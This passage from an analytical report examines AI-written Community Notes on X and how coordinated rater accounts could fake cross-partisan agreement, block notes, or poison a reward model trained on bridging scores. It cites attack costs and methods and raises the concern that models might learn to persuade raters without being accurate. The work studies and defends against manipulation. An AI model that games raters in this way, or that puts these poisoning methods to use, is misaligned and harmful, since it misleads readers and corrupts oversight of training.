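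Choosing different posts could produce such a gap on its own. Suppose every writer succeeds 20% of the time on easy posts and 5% of the time on hard ones. Volunteers write 200 notes on easy posts and 800 on hard ones, so 80 of their 1,000 notes succeed. A bot writes 700 notes on easy posts and 300 on hard ones, so 155 succeed. The bot's success rate is 15.5%, nearly double the volunteers' 8%, although its writing is no better.

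R Street found that AI notes had an advantage in every main topic. On politics, 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes reached helpful status. This makes it less likely that the bots did better just by avoiding politics, but they could still have written about easier posts within each topic. For example, a faked video of a senator is usually easier to correct than an accusation of election fraud.

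In the study, 88.8% of AI notes with a final verdict were judged helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Notes supported by only one side never get a verdict, so these percentages exclude them and are a poor guide to whether AI can win agreement on divisive subjects.

X's system and smaller bots all depend heavily on choosing posts well. Mahadevan's *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* describes one smaller bot that writes only about US politics and declines to write when the fact-check it finds doesn't address a post's exact claim. The gap nearly disappears in Li and Bakker's comparison on the same posts, which is the best available estimate of the writing itself. The choice of posts therefore probably explains much of R Street's result, though the two studies covered different bots.

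Renée DiResta, who researches election rumours, deliberately took on hard posts. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes her bot, which looks for requests for notes about US elections, then uses several models to select posts, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before submission. Finding evidence was harder than she expected because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials post explanations on social networks that the bot can't read without paid access. The bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

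Good evidence didn't guarantee that raters would agree on a note. Of the notes DiResta examined in June about Spencer Pratt's supposed zero votes in Los Angeles, AI bots wrote 13, and none of those appeared. EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026) reports that in October the rating service NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the midterms, and the other 93.1% had none. Partisan disagreement remained an obstacle even though AI was by then writing most of the notes that appeared on X.

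The quota gives bots with low hit rates fewer attempts. An election bot with a hit rate of 3% could submit about nine notes a day and would have access only to the smallest feed, while a bot that corrected recycled videos and reached 20% could submit 500 a day. This adds to the incentive, described earlier, to avoid disputed elections.

### Are raters approving false notes?

When Li and colleagues proposed RLCF, they worried that models would learn to persuade raters without being accurate. Today's models have some of the skill needed to do this. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But getting both political camps to approve a false note is a different task, and raters can check a note's source.

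Raters have not approved most of the erroneous AI-written notes that journalists have found so far. In October 2025, an AI writer claimed that a new video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters never approved the note. But screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. Another bot wrote a note as though Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021, and raters rejected it.

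These mistakes were fairly easy to spot. A more worrying one came from an X tool in which Grok drafts notes and contributors suggest changes. In the Los Angeles case, the tool wrote a calm note that cited reputable sources but supported the false claim about Pratt. It had confirmed that the screenshot was real but missed that it showed an incomplete update. Raters didn't approve the note, and the tool later corrected it. But raters didn't approve the accurate notes either, so the case is weak evidence that they can tell accurate notes from false ones.

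Li and Bakker found no sign that raters considered AI notes less accurate. Among ratings that weren't fully positive, 24.0% of those for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes marked the note as incorrect, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes also cited sources with somewhat better reputations. But raters don't recognise a persuasive false note as false, so testing for such notes requires experts to check a random sample of published AI notes, as medical reviewers did for the vaccine notes. Miller and colleagues, Li and Bakker, and R Street didn't run this kind of check.

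### Bland notes and unnecessary corrections

Li and colleagues also expected AI notes to become alike, and the AI notes in Li and Bakker's study do have a recognisable style. They averaged 36 words, compared with 27 for human notes, and required about two and a half more years of schooling to read. Critical raters were less likely to call them argumentative or biased than human notes (15.4% compared with 22.3%).

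None of these studies measured whether the notes increasingly resemble each other, which is a separate question from whether their style is neutral. X's system could encourage such uniformity, since one model selects among the drafts and one of the filters compares them with recent successes. A researcher could track the similarity of notes on comparable posts month by month and check whether new kinds of argument or source still appear.

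Raters often think AI notes are unnecessary. In R Street's study, this was the most common complaint about AI notes, given in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Li and Bakker found a similar gap. Their bot sometimes took jokes, satire or opinions literally and corrected them. R Street describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

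This looks more like pedantry than blandness. A bridging score gives developers useful feedback about it, because people on both sides can agree that a joke needs no correction. According to R Street, the independent developer behind the first published AI note improved his bot by adding a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric.

### When raters tell the model what to change

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, the tool that made the error in Los Angeles. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate the note and can write suggestions, which Grok may use in a new version. This is close to Li and colleagues' idea of collecting written explanations as well as ratings, but the feedback changes one note instead of training the model.

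*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 note versions produced up to early May, for 10,600 posts. Grok used 37.7% of suggestions that criticized sources, the highest rate for any type, but only 1.2% of those that expressed personal values. On average, the final versions scored higher than the first ones. Suggestions from people at the political extremes were associated with smaller improvements.

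The improvement may be partly due to chance. The system is more likely to replace a note after raters have judged it not helpful, so the versions it replaces include many with unusually low scores. Some of those scores are low by chance, and the next version would tend to score higher even if it were no better. To measure how much the suggestions help, X could have Grok revise a random half of the notes without seeing the suggestions.

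Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while the median human note had 23. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision means attracting many of the raters again. Training on predicted ratings avoids the wait for new ratings, but people still need to rate enough new notes to keep the predictions accurate.

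### Raters' time and human writers

Li and colleagues feared that large numbers of AI notes would exhaust the raters. Ratings per note have fallen as the supply of notes has grown, but this could happen without anybody rating less. Stronger evidence of fatigue would be the same people rating fewer notes, or rating less carefully, after seeing more AI drafts. De and colleagues' return rates don't show whether raters are tiring, because some people may not have known there was a new version.

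Two other measures show no clear decline. In R Street's data, which end in March 2026, the median AI note waited 6.0 hours for a verdict and the median human note 6.3 hours. *Briefing*, a newsletter item by DiResta and Alexios Mantzarlis (2026), reports that the share of notes still needing ratings has been fairly stable for three years. The Community Writer may be reducing the load on raters by deleting its weakest notes. But R Street also counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers dismissed an AI note as unnecessary, and it estimates that these took about 6,900 hours.

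The number of people writing Community Notes was falling before AI wrote many of them. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and that the number fell for most of 2025. Indicator's *Community Notes big in Japan* reports that the number of people writing in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025, while the worldwide total shrank.

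Human output held up better, staying between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during R Street's study. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that everyone other than the Community Writer, including other bots, wrote roughly 58,000 notes in four weeks in June. There was no sign of a collapse by then, even though AI had taken over half of the space that readers see.

It is less certain whether AI adds to volunteers' notes or replaces them. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers saw no need to offer an alternative. Without AI, some of these posts might never have received a note, but volunteers might have written notes on others. X could test this by keeping AI writers off a random set of posts and counting how many still received helpful notes.

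### One company writes most of the notes

Authorship of Community Notes was already concentrated when humans wrote them. In 2024, the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes, according to Indicator. AI has concentrated authorship much further. In November 2025, CJR found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes that appeared each day. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% of these notes by May 2026. It described the people behind the bots as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

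X itself turned out to be running most of this operation. DiResta and Mantzarlis calculated that six accounts using the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September 2026 and 55% of all notes that reached helpful status. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of their notes succeeded, a rate similar to that of other leading bots and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. Their dominance therefore seems to come more from volume and speed than from better notes.

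Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the public API and follows the same entry and quota rules as everyone else. But X can search its own posts and run Grok at a scale that would be expensive for an unpaid volunteer. When the Community Writer and another bot both write about a post, X's note comes first 90% of the time.

Letting X's bots write notes gives X back some of the power that Community Notes was meant to take away. Human raters can still reject anything the bots write, so the company can't publish a note on its own authority. But it now has great influence over which posts receive a proposed note, which evidence the note cites and how it describes the dispute. The bridging score can only select from notes that have been proposed.

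This also affects future training data. The Notable Post Model is already trained on every post that received a helpful note, whoever wrote the note. If X trains the next CN Grok on recent successful notes, more than half of its examples could come from earlier versions of X's own system. Raters will have approved those notes, but often without a human alternative to compare them with. Giving human-written notes extra weight in training would reduce the influence of the system's own notes, but X would also need a steady supply of human-written notes on the posts its bots now reach first.

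## Simulated and adversarial tests of manipulation

Human raters still decide which notes appear on X, so anyone who controls enough rater accounts can influence what X publishes, and also what a model learns if a developer trains it on the ratings.

### Where the protection ends

Bridging makes brigading harder because it discounts support that comes from only one side. In the earlier example, more supporters at +0.5 would not have raised note A's score of 0.2. But two helpful ratings from accounts at −0.5 would raise approval on that side from zero to 50% and the score to 0.45, enough to publish the note.

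The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so one group can fake cross-partisan agreement on a note by using accounts that first rate other notes as the opposing camp would.

Selvam and colleagues tested whether such manipulation is feasible, using a copy of X's public data rather than the live system. They simulated 100 accounts that rated existing notes so that they would appear to hold a wide range of views. The algorithm placed these accounts at positions from −0.4 to +0.4, so a single group could pass for people on both sides.

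### How many ratings it takes to fake agreement

The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would raise each unpublished note above the 0.40 threshold. They used only notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table gives the share of notes that fewer than ten ratings could raise above the threshold.

| Notes with a score below | Accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Accounts between −1 and +1 |
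|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (already rated clearly unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main result is the 10.7% figure for notes that score below the median. It assumes that attackers can occupy the full range of positions found among real raters, but the simulated accounts reached only 0.4 in either direction. Within that range, the figure is 7.0%.

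Selvam and colleagues call these "lower quality notes", but a low score can also mean that one camp rejected an accurate note. The 51 correct notes about the Los Angeles election also lacked consensus. Some of the notes an attacker could boost would therefore be worth publishing, so the table measures how easy it is to fake agreement, not to publish a falsehood.

The researchers estimate that attacking one note costs $30.50, which covers ten phone-verified accounts at $3 each for a month and 50 cents for the time to cast ten ratings. The estimate excludes the work of building a rating history. Each simulated account rated 100 notes, which would add about $50 for ten accounts at five cents per rating. Accounts must also be at least six months old. But an attacker could use the same accounts against many notes, and automation would make the ratings almost free.

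These estimates apply only to the core matrix factorization. They leave out X's other safeguards and assume that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In practice, once a note appears under a post, it attracts more ratings, which may cause it to be taken down again.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises a score

Selvam and colleagues also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes increase a note's score. The score is the height of a fitted line at the neutral point, and a vote far from that point can tilt the line in a way that raises it there.

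In the earlier example, note C had ten approving raters at +0.5 and a score of 0.31 with the published penalties. If a rater at +1 then rejects the note, its score jumps to about 1.3, because the line has to fall steeply between +0.5 and +1 and is therefore much higher when extended back to zero. When the most extreme members of a camp dislike a note, the camp's viewpoint can't explain why its other members like it. The model then counts their support as evidence of quality, although nobody on the other side has approved the note.

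This happens only when the existing raters sit close together and a new rater sits further out on the same side. The size of the effect also depends heavily on regularization. X's production system multiplies the penalties by the average number of ratings per note, which was about 69 in this dataset. With penalties that strong, the same vote would move note C only from 0.21 to 0.22. Selvam and colleagues expect that a "not helpful" rating will rarely be an attacker's best choice. The effect is still undesirable, because a person who sincerely rejects a note could help to publish it.

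### When many raters act in bad faith

Real data can't be used to determine which notes deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew the answer. They gave 20,000 notes a true level of helpfulness and a political lean, and 10,750 raters a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. The raters produced 1.84 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as those on X. They counted a note as deserving to appear if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and it didn't lean strongly to one side.

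Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish many deserving notes if each note had too few ratings. In a small test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the deserving notes unpublished. In the realistic setting, where a typical rater sees less than 1% of the notes, it left more than 40% unpublished, though the paper's discussion gives a slightly lower figure of 30–40% for the mildest conditions. The share left unpublished rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency.

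If notes were not polarized, the published ones were nearly as helpful on average as they would have been with perfect scoring. Almost 80% of the highly polarized notes that were published didn't deserve to be, partly because the study counts any note that leans strongly to one side as undeserving, however accurate it is.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who voted against notes that deserved to appear and otherwise behaved normally. When about 12% of raters did this all the time, without coordinating, the system published only undeserving notes.

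Coordinated raters attacked only the deserving notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed all of these notes without affecting notes that leaned the other way. The share of notes with the targeted leaning that appeared fell from around 20% to around 1%, and those that still appeared were undeserving. Coordinated groups making up 5% to 19% of raters could suppress 90% of the deserving notes they targeted, depending on how polarized the honest raters were and which notes the honest raters chose to rate.

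The paper attributes the breakdown to a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. Once bad raters are numerous enough to change the verdicts, the filter no longer catches them. In the coordinated attacks, most of the people it removed were honest. But the results were much the same when the researchers turned the filter off, so the filter can't be the whole explanation. The algorithm may also treat the conflict between honest and bad raters as the main political divide, though the paper doesn't test this. The 12% result comes from a population with no political polarization, so this conflict could easily be the largest disagreement in the data. The algorithm would then treat honest support for a good note as the preference of one camp.

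The simulation is a harsh test in some ways. Its bad raters recognise every deserving note, which real people couldn't do, and the filter is the only safeguard the paper describes. X's deployed system also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, requires support from both sides, recalculates scores without the most active raters and, more recently, compares those scores with ratings it has requested. The percentages are therefore better evidence about the basic algorithm than about how many people it would take to disable Community Notes.

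The percentages also refer to all raters. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters at the time, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 people. An attack on a single note needs far fewer accounts because it only has to outnumber the people who rate that note.

*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* reports that about 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth are the most politically one-sided. When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their helpful status. A very small group can therefore affect thousands of notes, though this doesn't mean that those ten people manipulated anything, since removing sincere ratings can also leave a note without enough support. The study also found that raters return to posts by the same authors more often than chance would predict,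 so the pool of people who judge notes on one politician may be quite small.

### A campaign to remove notes

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. The five accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets. They also wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

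Notes on these tweets lost their helpful status more often than usual, as expected if the campaign worked. But other Conservative supporters may have voted the same way, and election notes are contested anyway, so this doesn't prove that the five accounts caused the losses. The group also failed to remove some notes, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and neither the Conservative Party nor X responded to its questions.

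Accusations of manipulation have also come from the political right. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), an article in the conservative US magazine The Federalist, quotes a user of a Harris campaign chat server who wanted volunteers to block unwelcome notes on X. One user's message is weak evidence of an organised campaign, and it doesn't show that any note disappeared as a result.

In both cases, as in Shadow of Ezra's Telegram appeals, the aim was to remove notes. None of these efforts required the disguised accounts that Selvam and colleagues studied.

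### Why blocking is easier than promoting

Partisans who want to block a note can use their ordinary accounts, with histories they built up by voting sincerely. In the earlier example, four of the five raters in each camp approved of note B, giving it a score of 0.5. Two more "not helpful" ratings from one camp would reduce that camp's approval to four out of seven and the score to 0.39, just below the threshold. Promoting note A also took two ratings, but they had to come from accounts that looked like opponents of the note.

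Extra ratings from honest people make a note harder to block. If note B had fifty raters in each camp and the same approval rates, blocking it would take 17 hostile ratings. But many notes have only a few dozen ratings in total, and Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold. X gives published notes a small margin, which in some cases lets a note that reached 0.40 stay up until it falls below 0.39.

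People who want to block a note also benefit from timing. A note published through fake support becomes visible to everyone and attracts new raters, who can vote it down. A blocked note remains visible only to contributors, and if its status is Currently Rated Not Helpful, X collapses it by default, so they must choose to open it. X normally locks a note's status after two weeks. Even a temporary block can succeed, because posts get most of their reposts early.

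Bridging therefore gives each camp something like a veto, which it can use without coordination. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) measured the effect of disagreement around four elections. In each country, notes about the election reached helpful status less often than notes in general over the same period.

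| Election | Notes about the election | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status, probably because few raters want to defend a scam. Election notes may also be worse on average, and the study didn't measure how many of the hidden ones were accurate. But the algorithm should produce low success rates on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that its viewpoint scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they examined, so notes on subjects that split people along that divide will have difficulty passing. They point out that the platform's choice of threshold and regularization strength determines how much polarizing content goes uncorrected.

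Research on voting describes the same trade-off more generally. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) summarises work by Shahaf and colleagues on elections in which some voters are fake. "Safety" means that fake voters can't change the status quo against the will of genuine voters, and "liveness" means that genuine voters can still change it when the fake voters object. If 20% of voters are fake, a proposal needs more than 60% of all votes to guarantee that most genuine voters support it. If a third are fake, it needs more than two-thirds, which genuine voters can't provide by themselves, so safety and liveness are only possible together when fewer than a third are fake.

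On Community Notes, posts have no note by default. Stricter publication rules protect against bad notes, but they also let a smaller group block a good one. A developer can't fix both problems just by moving the threshold.

A blocking campaign is also hard to distinguish from sincere disagreement, since both produce the same ratings. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published against one side. But the share could also fall when one party's supporters spread a false story and sincerely reject the corrections, as may have happened in Los Angeles. Accounts' behavior across many notes, which Indicator examined, is better evidence of coordination than the scores are.

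### What the defences cost

Four of the seven people who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes at X, so they know the deployed safeguards well but also have an interest in presenting them favourably. Most of the safeguards make it harder to use false support to get a note published, and fewer protect a good note from a campaign to block it.

Correlated-rater detection flags accounts whose ratings match unusually often. X can drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change a lot. This can help against both promotion and blocking. It works better the more notes an attacker targets with the same accounts, which forces the attacker to pay for new ones. A group that attacks only once leaves less of a pattern. The system will probably sometimes discount sincere people who follow the same topics and share the same opinions.

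X also requires at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero before a note can appear. This rule would stop note C whatever its score, because the note has no support from the other side. It does little against synthetic consensus, because the attacker already has accounts on both sides. The rule also delays honest writers' notes, especially on subjects where one side has few raters.

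The most promising defence uses ratings that X has asked for. Attackers depend on choosing which notes to rate, so X now calculates a separate score from contributors it has invited to rate a note. Everyone can still rate any note they like, but if the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X invited 1% of contributors at random, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number invited. An attack that takes ten accounts and costs about $30 would then take 1,000 accounts and cost about $3,000.

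Selvam and colleagues argue that this needn't slow down publication, but that depends on enough invited people responding. A score based on a few ratings would be noisy and could hold back good notes by chance. Selvam and colleagues also calculate the added cost, but they don't measure how many attacks the check has stopped since X deployed it. Like the rule requiring support from both sides, the check only adds a condition for publication, so a high score among invited raters doesn't restore a good note that a campaign has voted down. X could let it do so, but a small sample could then overrule everyone else.

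Other defences also have drawbacks. Stricter identity checks make fake accounts more expensive but keep out some legitimate contributors. Tests to stop automated voting annoy everyone who rates notes, and a higher threshold for showing notes delays or hides more good ones. X could also stop publishing its ratings to make it harder for attackers to work out how the algorithm places accounts, but outside researchers use the same data to find weaknesses and suspicious accounts. X currently releases the ratings after 48 hours, so attackers can't see a note's current score.

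Goyal and colleagues propose changing the score itself, which could help against attempts to block notes as well as attempts to promote them. Their method, described earlier, gives raters more weight when their past ratings track the estimated quality of notes. In one test, they replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 real accounts with those of strict partisans, random voters and people who approve everything. The method gave these accounts about half to two-thirds of the influence of an average rater.

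The more relevant test for brigading used 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters, all with established histories. Each group voted against highly rated notes from the other side. Compared with the ordinary model, the new method reduced the average squared change in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, which corresponds to a reduction of about 4% to 22% in the typical change before squaring. That is useful, but most of the attack's effect remains. The test did not measure how many notes would have disappeared.

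An attacker could rate honestly for months to gain influence and then use it on a few important notes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a large enough group could distort the quality estimates that determine everyone's influence. They suggest giving recent ratings more weight, so that people would lose influence soon after they began to abuse it. A stricter version would give new raters no influence until they earned it. This would make new fake accounts less useful, but notes would take longer to collect enough ratings that count.

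### What changes when the score trains a model

Selvam and colleagues, Truong and colleagues, and Goyal and colleagues tested attacks on note scores. They did not train a language model on the manipulated scores, so the effects on a trained model can only be inferred.

The main difference is that an error can spread further through a reward model than through published notes. If attackers get a false note published, the damage is mostly limited to the posts that carry it, but a reward model learns general patterns and applies them to text that nobody has rated. Suppose accounts that appear to come from both camps keep approving notes that cite a particular website. The reward model could learn that citing the site predicts approval from both camps, and add 0.05 to the predicted score of any answer that cites it. If the original model cited the site in 200 of 1,000 answers, training with a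 strength of 10 would raise this to about 292, including answers on subjects the attackers never touched.

Extra ratings that raise a note's score from 0.20 to 0.30 leave it hidden from readers, but they could still affect a model trained on that score, because a training reward has no threshold. Counting the notes an attacker could get published therefore misses some ways to influence a model.

The larger amount of training data, however, should make a reward model harder to manipulate. Ten false ratings can decide whether one note is shown, but would probably have no noticeable effect on a reward model trained on many millions of ratings. The attacker would need to repeat the same bias across many notes, which takes more effort and gives methods for detecting correlated raters more evidence. It is hard to say how much repetition would be enough. Honest feedback gave only limited protection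 in the poisoning experiments by Hillel and colleagues, but those experiments didn't use a bridging score.

Blocking could do more damage than promotion because it teaches a model what to leave out. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, coordinated raters suppressed notes leaning one way without affecting the others. A reward model trained on such ratings would predict low approval for accurate corrections of one party and normal approval for corrections of the other. The chatbot could then become evasive about only one party's false claims. The same thing would happen if one camp sincerely rejected those corrections, so removing fake accounts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

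X's quota for AI writers already creates a milder version of this risk. If the three extra helpful verdicts in the earlier quota example came from synthetic consensus, the attackers would have given the writer another 90 attempts a day. Such errors matter more because a few AI writers produce a large share of the notes readers see. Indicator found that the leading AI writers' choice of languages and topics already reflects biases in how their operators set them up, and a distorted reward would add another bias.

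Unlike an open platform, a developer can recruit raters, verify who they are and assign them answers at random, so attackers can't choose their targets. This is close to X's check on invited ratings, but the developer could use the assigned ratings as the training data itself. However, the developer would decide who belongs to the panel, so the ratings would lose some of the independence that made public ratings attractive. A developer that prefers public ratings would have to filter them before training, because most of X's safeguards only stop a note from appearing and leave the suspicious ratings in the data. It should also record which ratings went into each reward model. If it later discovers a manipulation campaign, correcting the notes' scores won't change a model already trained on them, and the developer will have to retrain it.

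Researchers could test these inferences without interfering with a live platform. They could add coordinated ratings to a copy of the Community Notes data, train one model on the original ratings and another on the altered ones, and compare the models' answers on subjects that the added ratings didn't cover.
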